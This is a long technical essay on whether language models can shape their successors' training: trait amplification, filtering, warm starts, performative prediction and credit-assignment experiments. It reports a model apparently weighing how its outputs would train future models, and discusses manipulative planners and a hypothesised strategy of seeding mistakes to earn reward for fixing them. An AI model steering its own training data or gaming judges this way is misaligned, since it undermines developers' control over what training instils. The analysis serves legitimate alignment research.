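Copying could strengthen a trait if each successor exaggerated the version in its training text. Roe and colleagues tested for this with seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy, superstitious optimism and a mystical tone that they call bliss. They fine-tuned an initial model to show one trait, had it generate text, trained a fresh copy of the initial model on that text, and repeated the cycle. Another language model scored each cycle's answers for the trait from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if, in the fourth cycle or later, the score was at least 15 points above that of the first model with the trait.

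In the version of the experiment by Roe and colleagues that was closest to web scraping, models with only pretraining wrote free-form documents instead of chat answers. Of 270 runs, 12 met the threshold for amplification. In most of the others, the trait faded or stayed roughly constant.

Amplification was also rare in the chat experiments, and small changes removed it. Superstitious optimism grew stronger when 24 examples were used to instil it and each cycle used 30 or 40 generated examples. With 26 examples instead of 24, it dropped to nearly zero by the sixth cycle. Roe and colleagues repeated the successful runs with new random seeds. Starting from the same trait-bearing model, none of ten repeats reproduced the growth in optimism, and five of ten reproduced a case of growing sycophancy. When they also retrained that model, none of the repeats reproduced the growth. Larger amounts of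 generated text mostly made traits last longer. Bliss persisted for at least 20 cycles in some runs but did not grow.

When a trait did grow, the writing usually got worse. One model trained for optimism ended up writing mostly strings of lucky emoji. A developer would be unlikely to release such a model, which limits this kind of growth in practice.

The main exception was *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model to favour a chosen answer over a rejected one. Roe and colleagues took the chosen answers from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model. Traits reliably grew when each cycle continued from the previous cycle's weights, often while the text stayed fairly coherent. Restarting each cycle from the initial model mostly eliminated this growth. It persisted in only one configuration, which used a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and stopped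 there after the second cycle.

A trait's growth under DPO doesn't show that author models received credit for their successors' results either. Every comparison favoured the latest model's style over the initial model's, so the updates kept pushing in the same direction. Like OpenAI's Nerdy reward, this was a local preference, and no comparison used the loss of a model trained later.

The experiments used only a dozen test questions per trait and far less text than pretraining does, so the figure of 12 in 270 is a poor guide to how often traits would grow on the web. But this result and the owl experiment together answer the objection, because both research teams restarted from the initial model, left the author models untouched, and still saw traits survive for ten or more rounds.

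### What selective retention adds

Riis's unfiltered case gives every text the same chance of reaching the successor. In practice, some texts drop out at publication, crawling or filtering. Let w(x) be the probability that a text x, once written, ends up in the successor's training data. If the author model writes x with probability p₁(x), then the text that survives has the distribution

p₂(x) = p₁(x) w(x) / Σᵧ p₁(y) w(y)

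where the sum runs over all possible texts. A successor trained from scratch on this text fits p₂, given enough data and capacity. (A successor that starts from the author model's weights needs a different analysis.)

Suppose an author model writes equally often in two styles, and that users and filters keep 90 percent of the texts in style A but only 60 percent of those in style B. Out of 1,000 texts, 450 in style A and 300 in style B survive, so the successor writes in style A 60 percent of the time. If its output goes through the same process, the ratio of A to B grows by a factor of 1.5 again:

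| Model | Share of style A | Share of style B |
|---|---|---|
| Author model | 50% | 50% |
| First successor | 60% | 40% |
| Second successor | 69% | 31% |
| Third successor | 77% | 23% |

By the sixth successor, style A makes up about 92 percent, though no gradient step ever changed a model because of what happened to the text it wrote. Similarly, a farmer who sows seed only from the tallest plants gets a taller crop over the years, but no plant grows taller because its seed was chosen.

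The result can look exactly like the work of a reward. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied users who pick their favourite from several outputs. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for a prompt, and a public dataset called JourneyDB collects the ones that users chose to enlarge. In the mathematical model, a picture's chance of being the favourite is proportional to e raised to the power r(x), where r(x) is how much people like it. If users choose from a very large number of outputs each time, then after t generations

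pₜ(x) ∝ p₀(x) e^(t r(x))

where p₀ is the first model's distribution and ∝ means "proportional to". Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model directly on a score for what people like, has the same solution if its penalty for departing from p₀ has strength 1/t. Yet none of the models in the chain ever receives r. Each one only imitates the pictures that survived. With four pictures to choose from, the effect is weaker, and Ferbach and colleagues show that no picture can become more than four times as likely in one generation.

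Selection by users or filters is therefore another reason a model's text alone cannot show whether training gave credit. The text they keep need not be the text that lowers the successor's loss, but it can be. Some developers, for example, discard text that a reference model predicts badly. If such a filter keeps more of an author model's predictable writing, its successors will write more predictably, and their text may become easier for later models to predict. One would fear this outcome from the cross-generation gradient, but filtering can produce it without anyone computing that gradient.

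Pretraining filters keep more of some kinds of text than others. Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, put human and machine-written YouTube comments through a typical pretraining pipeline, which removed near-duplicates and checked readability and predictability. The pipeline kept the most from the human comments and from those a mixture of models had written on assigned themes. It kept less of what single models wrote without assigned themes, and Tripto and colleagues attribute the difference to diversity.

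Other filters favour text that resembles model output. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes how the developers of DCLM, an open project on training data, built a quality filter with model-written instruction data as good examples and ordinary web text as bad ones. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found that learned quality filters score some machine-generated text above genuine web text.

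When a text has to pass several filters, their effects multiply. *The Alignment Game* (2025) models a system in which a model's owner selects outputs for training and the public then selects from what the new model writes, with each selection multiplying the distribution by its own factor. If users kept styles A and B at rates of 0.9 and 0.6 and the developer's filter kept them at 0.6 and 0.9, neither style would gain. OpenAI deliberately used retention against the goblins by filtering creature words out of the training data. This sets w(x) close to zero for those texts, so a successor cannot copy the habit from them, however often an author model writes about goblins.

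The shares in the table also assume that the successor trains only on its predecessor's text. If people instead wrote 60 percent of every corpus and used the two styles equally, style A would rise to 54 percent in the first successor and level off at about 56 percent, because the human text keeps pulling the share back toward 50 percent. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) proves a related result for models whose outputs and users' tastes influence each other. If the models train only on selected model output, an early lead can make one outcome permanent. With enough fixed reference data in the mix, the process converges to the same distribution from any starting point. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) shows that selection by people with different tastes can preserve several kinds of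 output, where a single fixed taste would leave only one.

A zero gradient doesn't discourage a model from shaping its successor's training data, and a model that has goals for other reasons may still try. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) describe noticing, while reviewing routine tests, that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally considered, unprompted, how its outputs might be used to train future models, and took this into account when deciding how to act.

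## When the successor starts from the author's weights

In the cases so far, the author model and the successor had separate weights. In a *warm start*, a developer begins the successor's training from the author model's weights instead of random ones. The stored file θ₁ does not change, but the optimiser adjusts a copy of it, and the new training data may include text that those weights produced. The gradient of the successor's loss then updates weights copied from the model that wrote the text, which raises the question of what behaviour it reinforces.

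### Models that inherited weights

The best-documented recent case is Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its predecessor, Kimi K2, has 1.04 trillion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. According to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the developers took a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from near the end of K2's pretraining and trained it on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images. K2 also supplied some of the text. For fine-tuning, the developers used K2, a reasoning version of it and several in-house models to generate candidate answers, which were then checked in several stages.

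DeepSeek built DeepSeek-V3.1, released in August 2025, on the base checkpoint of its earlier V3 model. The company trained that checkpoint on another 630 billion tokens and then 209 billion more, mainly so that the model could handle longer documents.

Weights also pass between companies. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, which makes programming tools, continued the pretraining of another company's model, Kimi K2.5, on mostly code. If that data included text generated by Kimi K2.5, Cursor trained Kimi's weights on the model's own output.

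Some developers copy only a few weights, or none. The Korean company Upstage changed the architecture between Solar Open 1 and Solar Open 2, so only 5.69 billion of the new model's 250 billion weights, about 2.3 percent, could come from the old one. In a test reported in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), a slightly smaller version needed only 12.6 billion tokens to reach a given loss with the copied weights, compared with 21.5 billion without them. DeepSeek trained its later DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from scratch on 45 trillion tokens, according to the hosting company DeepInfra.

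K2.5 and V3.1 both started from pretraining checkpoints. The earlier models that answered users had been trained further, so the weights that wrote most of their public text were close to the inherited weights but not identical. For now, we assume the two sets of weights are the same, to make the argument easier to follow.

### Two terms in one derivative

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general framework for models that influence their own data. They call a prediction *performative* if it affects what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

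Let D(x; θ) be the share of the corpus that text x makes up after a developer deploys a model with weights θ, and let ℓ(x; θ) be that model's loss on x. The *performative risk* is the model's average loss on the text that follows from its own deployment:

PR(θ) = Σₓ D(x; θ) ℓ(x; θ)

The weights appear twice, so the product rule gives two terms:

∇PR(θ) = Σₓ D(x; θ) ∇ℓ(x; θ) + Σₓ ℓ(x; θ) ∇D(x; θ)

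*How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) uses this split. The first term captures how changing the weights lowers the loss on a fixed set of text, and the second captures how it lowers the loss by changing which text appears. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a later survey, calls these two ways of lowering the loss *learning* and *steering*.

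With separate weights, the author model's weights could steer the corpus, but only the successor's were trained on it. A warm start puts both roles in the same set of weights, but training still provides no gradient for steering, because the software treats the stored corpus as a constant and computes only the first term, in this round and every later one. The procedure never compares the corpus it got with the one that slightly different weights would have produced.

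*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, by Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, analyses a procedure very close to repeated warm starts, called *lazy deploy*. A developer deploys a model, collects data that arise under it, takes many gradient steps from the deployed weights, and deploys the result. In *greedy deploy*, the paper's other procedure, the developer redeploys after every step, so each update affects the next example. The developer still computes each gradient with its example held fixed, even though earlier updates influenced that example. Under the same conditions, both procedures converge to the same point, where the first term is zero.

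### Stable points and optimal points

Perdomo and colleagues call weights *performatively stable* if no other weights would do better on the text that follows from deploying them:

θ_stable minimises Σₓ D(x; θ_stable) ℓ(x; θ) over θ

Weights are *performatively optimal* if they have the lowest performative risk, so that every candidate faces the text that its own deployment would bring about:

θ_optimal minimises Σₓ D(x; θ) ℓ(x; θ) over θ

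A developer can check for stability by retraining on the current corpus and seeing whether anything improves. Optimality is much harder to check, because the current corpus doesn't show what the web would look like after a different deployment.

The example of a phrase that appears in the corpus at the rate q = 0.2 + 0.4p shows how far apart the two can be. With shared weights, p is both how often the model writes the phrase and the probability the model assigns to it.

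Full retraining sets p to the phrase's rate in the latest corpus. Starting from 0.5, p falls to 0.4, then 0.36, then 0.344, and approaches 1/3. At p = 1/3, the phrase appears in a third of all documents, so retraining leaves p unchanged. In this example, that stable point matches how often people use the phrase.

Now score p on the corpus that it helps to create. The squared-error loss is

PR(p) = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = 0.2 + 0.2p²

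which is lowest at p = 0. A model with p = 0 never writes the phrase and gives it no chance of appearing, although people still put it into a fifth of the documents in the corpus. The forecast is wrong, and being wrong costs 0.04. But the corpus is more uniform, so the unavoidable part of the loss falls from 0.222 at the stable point to 0.16. The total is 0.20, which beats 0.222.

Splitting the slope of PR into its two terms shows where each kind of training would stop:

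| p | Rate q | Slope from learning | Slope from steering | Total slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 1/3 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0.20 | −0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

Gradient descent on the learning slope alone stops at 1/3. The steering slope there would push p lower still, but nobody computes it. (It is zero at p = 0.5 only because a forecast of one half has the same loss whether or not the phrase appears.)

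Steering can also favour exaggeration. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. The chance of heads is 70 percent, plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50 percent. A forecast of 75 percent is therefore exactly right. But the forecast with the lowest expected loss is about 83 percent, although the coin then lands heads only about 77 percent of the time. The higher forecast has a lower expected loss because it makes the coin less random.

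### When retraining settles down

Retraining doesn't always reach a stable point. The standard theorem, from Perdomo and colleagues, assumes that the loss has upward curvature of at least γ in every direction, that the gradient changes by at most β for each unit of change in the data, and that the data shift by at most ε for each unit of change in the weights. Here ε measures how strongly the model influences its data. If ε is smaller than γ/β, full retraining converges to a single stable point, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ. In the phrase example, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.4, and the distance to 1/3 shrinks to 40 percent of its previous value each round, consistent with this bound.

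Perdomo and colleagues also show that, under slightly different conditions, stable and optimal points lie close together if the influence is weak. Without such conditions they can be far apart. Izzo and colleagues construct a case in which full retraining alternates forever between two extreme answers. Small gradient steps on the same problem can settle, but at a value twice the optimal one.

The loss of a large language model isn't bowl-shaped in its weights, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a real lineage will settle. The framework also assumes that the data depend only on the latest deployment, while real crawls pick up pages from years of older models. However, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report a version of the result for generative models that train on their own output, in which retraining converges if the share of generated data is small enough. The steering term is missing regardless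 of these conditions, so even a lineage that never settles gets only the learning term at each step.

### Forecasts that come true

For probability forecasts, stability has a simpler meaning. Treutlein and Hudson study a setting where announcing a probability p changes the event's actual probability to f(p). A *fixed point* is a forecast that remains correct after the announcement, so f(p) = p. They prove that the fixed points are exactly the performatively stable forecasts if the score is *strictly proper*, meaning that for an event the forecaster can't influence, only the true probability gets the best expected score. The logarithmic loss used to train language models is strictly proper.

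They also work out the direction in which training with a stop-gradient pushes the forecast:

g′(p) (f(p) − p)

Here g′(p) is a positive number that depends on the scoring rule (for squared error it is 2). The forecast goes up if the event happens more often than the forecaster predicts, and down if it happens less often. The formula contains no reward for making the event itself easier to predict.

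There may be several fixed points, in which case the starting point matters. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper's AI that publishes the probability of a bank run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the forecast, and with the example's response curve, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would each be accurate once readers had reacted. Treutlein and Hudson's convergence result requires f to have a slope below 1 at the fixed point. The slopes at these three points are 0.4, about 1.2 and 0.64, so small training steps would move a forecast that starts below 60 percent toward 10 percent, and one that starts above it toward 90 percent. The difference matters greatly to the bank, but only the starting forecast determines which outcome training reaches. In a lineage of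 warm starts, each model starts from the previous model's final forecast.

Oesterheld and colleagues consider a forecaster that maximises its score after its forecast has influenced the outcome. They prove that if the world's response varies smoothly and somewhat randomly with the forecast, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts that put some probability at exactly zero or one. They also show that its error is at most proportional to how strongly the forecast moves the outcome. In the phrase example, this bound is 0.2 at p = 0, which equals the model's error there. Their simulations often produced errors above 5 or 10 percent. For yes-or-no questions, a well-designed score can bring the best forecast as close to a fixed point as one likes, but they show that this is impossible with three or more outcomes. A language model chooses among many thousands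 of tokens, so if training did reward steering, a better scoring rule would not make it harmless.

### What it would cost to compute the steering term

Some methods add the second term back, but they need information that retraining doesn't collect. Izzo and colleagues' method estimates how the data respond by comparing the latest deployment with earlier ones. It needs at least as many earlier deployments as the model has weights, or it starts fitting noise. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) gives an algorithm that nudges each weight up and down and collects new data with each nudged model deployed. One such update to a model the size of Kimi K2 would take more than two trillion deployments.

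Other methods could bring the steering term back with less computation. Treutlein and Hudson point out that policy gradients would restore it, as would learning a table of the score each possible forecast tends to earn and then picking the highest entry. A search over training settings could also restore it, by a different mechanism. For text that a model writes itself, the policy gradient needs no nudged models, only ∇log P(x; θ₁) multiplied by a reward.

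Ordinary next-token training already computes half of that product.

### Credit for text that survives

The loss on a text x is −log P(x; θ), so a gradient step on x moves the weights along ∇log P(x; θ). If the successor starts from the same weights θ₁ that generated x, the first step moves along ∇log P(x; θ₁), the direction a policy gradient would use. In effect, the reward is 1 for every text in the corpus and 0 for all others.

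If everything the author model wrote goes into the corpus, all its texts have the same reward, and the expected first step is zero, as for any policy gradient with a common reward:

Σₓ P(x; θ₁) ∇log P(x; θ₁) = Σₓ ∇P(x; θ₁) = ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities of all possible texts always add up to 1. A model that trains on a representative sample of its own writing has, on average, no reason to change. A particular batch will still push the weights somewhere, but only by chance. The phrase example has the same property under its squared-error loss. At p = 0.5, the model's own documents contribute nothing to the learning slope, and the whole 0.2 comes from the documents that people wrote.

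Users, crawlers and filters don't keep everything, however. Let w(x) again be the probability that a text reaches the training data once the author model has written it. The expected first step, per text written, is now

Σₓ P(x; θ₁) w(x) ∇log P(x; θ₁) = Σₓ w(x) ∇P(x; θ₁) = ∇W(θ₁)

where W(θ) = Σₓ P(x; θ) w(x) is the average survival rate of text from a model with weights θ. The step is exactly the gradient of that survival rate. Dividing by the number of texts that survive, instead of the number written, changes its length and leaves its direction alone.

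So a warm start combined with filtering trains the weights towards text that survives the filter, although the developer only meant to train on a cleaned corpus. Filtering already made successors with separate weights write more like the surviving text. With a warm start, the update also applies to the weights that produced the text and depends on what happened to that text afterwards, so it is credit in the sense used for the goblins and the owls.

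Take the two styles from the earlier filtering example, where users and filters kept 90 percent of texts in style A and 60 percent of those in style B. If the author model writes in style A with probability s, the survival rate is 0.9s + 0.6(1 − s), which rises by 0.3 for each unit of s. At s = 0.5 the derivative of the log-probability is 2 for a text in style A and −2 for one in style B, so the expected step is

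0.5 × 0.9 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.6 × (−2) = 0.3

as the formula requires. Without a filter it would be 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−2) = 0.

The same formula holds if w(x) counts copies instead of giving a probability. A text that strangers repost fifty times then gets fifty times the credit of one that appears once, unless the developer removes duplicates. The formula assumes that each text has its own fixed w(x), but when duplicates are removed, a text's chance of being kept depends on what else the crawler found.

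Developers sometimes use this effect on purpose. In *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*, a model attempts many problems, a checker discards the failures, and the same model or another one trains on the successes. *Kimi K2.5* mentions using attempts from reinforcement learning in this way. If the same model makes the attempts and trains on the successes, w(x) is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, W is the model's success rate, and the first step raises that rate. The same mathematics applies to web text, but the developer hasn't chosen most of the factors that decide whether a text survives.

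### Why only the first step is exact

The derivation holds only if the text comes from the current weights. After one training step it no longer does, because the weights have changed and the corpus was generated by the original ones.

Suppose the step size is 0.1, so the first step takes s from 0.50 to 0.53. The texts on disk still come from a model that wrote in style A half the time. The expected second step is

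0.5 × 0.9 / 0.53 − 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.47 ≈ 0.21

although the true slope of the survival rate is still 0.3. The steps keep shrinking, and training stops at s = 0.6, the share of style A among the surviving texts. A real policy gradient would draw fresh samples after every update and continue until the model wrote only in style A. Without a filter, later steps pull the weights back. If chance took s to 0.53, the next expected step would be about −0.12, towards the 0.5 that the corpus contains.

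One can correct for the mismatch by multiplying each text's contribution by P(x; θ)/P(x; θ₁), the ratio of its probability under the current weights to its probability under the weights that wrote it. The reinforcement learning objective in *Kimi K2.5* contains such a ratio, with bounds on its value. Pretraining has no such ratio, so the loss on a scraped page doesn't depend on who wrote it.

Credit for survival therefore stops accumulating within a training run and resumes with the next deployment. The new model writes in style A 60 percent of the time, people and filters select from its output, and the next warm start begins with another step along the survival gradient. Short training runs between frequent deployments follow that gradient closely. Long runs on one corpus mostly fit the text that survived, as a successor with random starting weights eventually would too.

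The match is also looser in practice even at the first step. If the successor starts from weights θ₀ and the text came from θ₁, the expected step is

Σₓ P(x; θ₁) w(x) ∇log P(x; θ₀)

and this isn't zero even when nothing is filtered out. It moves the successor towards the author model's way of writing, which is ordinary copying. A pretraining checkpoint such as the one behind K2.5 would first have to learn to sound like the chat model whose answers people posted, and that probably outweighs any signal about which answers survived. Solar Open 2, with almost 98 percent of its weights random at the start, has nearly everything to learn.

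Missing prompts have a similar effect. The author model wrote x in answer to a request, but the web page usually shows x alone. The successor therefore has to predict x without the request, which gives x a different probability even if the weights are the same. Optimisers such as AdamW, used for Composer 2, and MuonClip, used for Kimi K2, also rescale the gradient before applying it, so the step needn't point exactly along ∇W. The survival gradient thus applies most directly to a model that trains on its own samples, with their prompts, soon after producing them. Fine-tuning on a model's own checked answers comes close to these conditions, while pretraining on scraped pages is much further from them.

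### Survival and later losses

In the phrase example at p = 0.5, credit for L₂ would push p down, but credit for survival can push it up. Suppose a filter kept 80 percent of the documents with the phrase and 70 percent of the others, perhaps because the phrase made them look more professional. The model's own documents would then push p up, even though using the phrase less often would still make the corpus easier to predict. The filter made its decisions before L₂ existed, and would have made the same ones however badly the successor predicted.

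The two kinds of credit can coincide if the filter itself measures predictability. Suppose a developer scores each text by its loss ℓ(x) under a fixed reference model and keeps it with probability w(x) = a − bℓ(x), where a and b are positive constants that keep w(x) between 0 and 1. The constant a drops out, as it did in the unfiltered case, and the expected first step becomes

∇W(θ₁) = −b ∇ Σₓ P(x; θ₁) ℓ(x)

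This is a steering term. It changes the author model's weights so that the model produces text the reference model can predict more easily, and the developer has used only a filter and a warm start. Real filters more often apply a cut-off, and the step then raises the share of text that falls below it. The reference model is also not the successor, so how much of this credit carries over to L₂ depends on how similar the two models' predictions are. They may be quite similar if both models were trained on much the same web text.

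## When the same weights write the text and later profit from it

With a warm start, a model can end up training on text generated with its own weights. If that text is easy to predict, the loss is lower. The gradient treats the text as fixed, so it doesn't reinforce the weights for having produced predictable text. But a learning rule can reward a behaviour without computing its consequences, if the behaviour tends to coincide with good results.

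Suppose an action slightly lowers the current round's reward but makes the next round easier. A learner that counts only the current round should avoid it. But if the learner acts in streaks, then when it takes this action, it probably also took it in the previous round, which made the current round easier. The action therefore tends to coincide with high rewards that the earlier action produced. A rule that scores each action by the average reward that came with it may then rank it higher. This is *credit by correlation*, in which the present action gets credit because it is evidence of what the learner did before.

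### Playing against one's own last move

Krueger and colleagues tested for this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma. In the original game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In this version, the agent's opponent is its own previous action. In each round the agent cooperates or defects, without seeing what it did the round before, and receives one of four rewards:

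| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per round, and one that always defects earns −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the *discount factor*, the weight a learner gives to future rewards, to zero. They wanted the agent to defect, and counted mostly cooperating as failing the test.

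Cooperating here means writing predictable text and doing somewhat worse on the current task as a result. The same weights benefit later.

### Why policy gradients learn to defect

The simplest agent had a single adjustable number, which set its probability of defecting, and it learned by policy gradient. These agents learned to defect. (Adding a process that copies the best performers can change this, but that is selection among learners.)

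The result isn't obvious, because a single policy-gradient update doesn't distinguish rewards an action caused from rewards that only followed it. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that such methods make an action more likely if a reward follows it, whatever effect the action had on the reward. An agent that cooperated in the last round gets a higher reward in this one, and the update reinforces whatever it does now.

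Joe Carlsmith raises this worry in the report *Scheming AIs* (2023), using an agent that each day either takes a reward of 1 for itself or gives a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. A day that begins with an inherited 10 goes far better than average, so perhaps training reinforces the generous policy that led to it. Working through the numbers shows why it doesn't. If the agent chooses each option half the time, its average reward is 5.5, and each update depends on how far the day's reward is from that average:

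| | Gives | Takes |
|---|---|---|
| Inherits 10 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Inherits nothing | −5.5 | −4.5 |
| Average | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Good days reinforce both options and bad days discourage both. These effects cancel, leaving only the difference of 1 that the current choice makes. The same cancellation occurs if the agent favours one option, because for given weights it draws its action at random, independently of what it inherited. The inherited reward is therefore common to both options and produces no update on average. Carlsmith compares this to causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it causes, not by what it is evidence of.

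### How averaging can favour cooperation

*Q-learning* instead keeps an estimate of the reward each action brings, called a Q-value, and usually picks the action with the higher Q-value. In this experiment the discount factor was zero and the agent observed nothing, so each Q-value was the average reward over all the rounds in which the agent had taken that action.

The agents also explored. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) describes the usual rule, in which an agent takes its preferred action with probability 1 − ε and picks uniformly at random with probability ε. Krueger and colleagues set ε to 0.1. Half of the random picks are the preferred action, so the agent takes it 95 percent of the time.

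Across all 30 runs, 10 agents mostly cooperated. The five runs shown in the body of their paper make cooperation look more common than it was, because in three of them the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. Carlsmith reprints five other runs, in which two agents cooperated almost 90 percent of the time and three learned to defect.

Krueger and colleagues also helped those agents cooperate by starting each one as if it had just cooperated and giving it one invented memory of defecting and receiving −0.5. Without that start, the agents always learned to defect. Some agents that had it were still cooperating in runs of 50,000 rounds, though the researchers say they have no proof that the cooperation would continue indefinitely.

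The reward table shows how averaging can favour the wrong action. Suppose the agent prefers to cooperate for 1,000 rounds and prefers to defect for another 1,000. In the cooperating period, 95 percent of rounds follow a cooperation, so defecting earns 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × (−0.5) = 0.45 on average, and cooperating earns 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × (−1) = −0.05. In the defecting period, only 5 percent of rounds follow a cooperation, so the averages drop to −0.45 for defecting and −0.95 for cooperating.

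| Period | Rounds cooperating | Average reward | Rounds defecting | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly cooperating | 950 | −0.05 | 50 | 0.45 |
| Mostly defecting | 50 | −0.95 | 950 | −0.45 |
| Both together | 1,000 | −0.095 | 1,000 | −0.405 |

Defecting is better by 0.5 in each period, but cooperating looks better by 0.31 when we pool the periods, because the agent mostly cooperated in good times and defected in bad ones. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. The agent's own actions made the times good or bad, but its averages don't reflect that.

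Actual agents did not go through two long, equal periods. In the runs that ended in cooperation, both Q-values hovered around −0.07. The reward table suggests why the two values stayed so close. While the agent mostly cooperates, its occasional random defections usually earn 0.5, which raises the average for defecting. Once that average passes the one for cooperating, the agent switches to defecting. Its first defection earns 0.5, but each one after that earns −0.5, so the average soon falls and the agent switches back.

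The reported numbers fit this account. For defecting and cooperating to each average −0.07, 57 percent of defections and 7 percent of cooperations must have come right after a defection. An agent switches from cooperating to defecting as often as it switches back, give or take one, so these figures imply that it cooperated about 86 percent of the time, which is within the reported range. If it had cooperated this often but defected at random times, defecting would have averaged about 0.36, much more than cooperating.

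Krueger and colleagues also broke the correlation by rotating several learners through several copies of the environment, so that each learner inherited another's last action. With this rotation, none of the Q-learning agents came to cooperate most of the time.

### Traits that accompany a reward

Policy gradients cancel rewards inherited from earlier rounds, but they don't cancel correlations between features of the same output. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, studied traits that rise or fall in training although the reward doesn't target them. For a trait that one can read off a model's outputs, its average level T changes in one update by

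ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here, s is how strongly an output shows the trait, and ω is the output's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive if outputs with more of the trait tend to gain probability. This covariance is part of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a population's average traits.

In a simulation by Soubki and colleagues, a trait had no effect on the reward, yet it rose with training in versions where it was more common among good answers and fell in versions where it was more common among bad ones. They also trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic with hints from a user, rewarding only correct answers. When the training hints were right 75 or 90 percent of the time, two of the three runs in each condition produced a model that followed almost every wrong hint. With no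 hints, or with hints that were right at most a quarter of the time, wrong hints had almost no effect on the trained model. The simulation shows more cleanly that training can change a trait that doesn't affect the reward, because in the arithmetic experiment following a mostly reliable hint does earn reward.

The equation is an identity, so it holds for any update and cannot be used to forecast where training will go. But it does show that a benefit can contribute to the covariance only if it differs between outputs in the same update. If an author model's earlier text has made the current training data easier, all the outputs in an update share that benefit, so it adds nothing to the covariance. Predictable writing could still spread by accompanying something the reward favours, but not because of its effect on later training.

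### Free riders

*Partial Agency* makes a free-rider argument that even if the same network shapes the data and later benefits, the benefit may go to parts of the network that didn't shape the data. Once a manipulative pattern has made a later question easy, the gradient strengthens whatever helps answer that question, including patterns that did nothing to make it easy. Demski calls these free riders parasites. They get the same benefit as the manipulative pattern without the disadvantage of manipulating the data, so they gain influence relative to it. Eventually the manipulative pattern may have too little influence left to change the data.

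Demski makes the same argument about Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that weights every computable hypothesis by its simplicity and past accuracy. The method doesn't account for which hypothesis was dominant when a prediction changed the world.

Suppose a manipulative hypothesis has 99 percent of the weight and a free rider has 1 percent. Both predict the easier data equally well, but manipulating adds 0.1 to the manipulator's logarithmic loss each round. The free rider's weight relative to the manipulator's therefore grows by a factor of e^0.1, or about 1.105, each round, and the free rider has the larger weight after 46 rounds.

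In the prisoner's dilemma, free riding means defecting right after cooperating, which earns 0.5. Q-learning could sustain cooperation only because defections came in streaks, so more than half followed another defection and earned −0.5.

Demski's argument has an exception when a single coherent structure both manipulates the data and exploits the result, because that structure receives the gradients from both questions. An ordinary pattern might do both by chance, but Demski considers that fragile, because other patterns could learn to give the easy answer too. The exception is more plausible for a network that contains a learned planner, a process that searches for ways to reach a goal. It would be hard for other patterns to exploit the planner's strategy, because they lack enough information about it. Demski adds that such a planner need not manipulate anything, since its goal may concern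 only the current question, or it may never have the opportunity.

In the comments, one reader suggested that training might favour models with long-range goals because they are simpler than models that disregard part of their own influence. Demski agreed that manipulators might therefore appear in practice, but expected them to lose in the long run if training penalises manipulation. They disagree partly about whether real training lasts long enough for manipulators to lose.

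### Making mistakes in order to correct them

*AI Mistake Seeding*, a 2026 forum post, suggests that chatbots might learn to make simple mistakes in order to earn reward by correcting them in the next message. The post presents this as a hypothesis and reports no experiment. The idea assumes that the human or AI judge rates a good correction highly enough compared with an answer that was right from the start. The main objection, which the post also gives, is that training usually rewards only the latest response, so it would teach the model to correct mistakes but not to make them.

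The post's proposed way around this is repeated training, in which the model also writes the conversations for the next round. In its example, four styles of response start out equally common. In style A the model is helpful, in style B it makes small mistakes and corrects any it finds, and in styles C and D it is harmful. The judge discards three quarters of the C and D responses, a quarter of the B responses and few of the A responses, and the model trains on the rest. B is now more common than at the start, so the next conversations contain more mistakes, and B responses do better because they correct them. Over many rounds, B might come to dominate.

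Whether it does depends on how A handles the mistakes. Suppose the judge always keeps 90 percent of A's responses, and keeps all of B's in conversations that contain a mistake. Suppose the share of new conversations with a mistake equals B's share of the previous round. B's share rises from 25 to 35 percent in the first round because C and D are disappearing. It then peaks at about 41 percent and declines, because B would need mistakes in more than 60 percent of conversations to do better than A.

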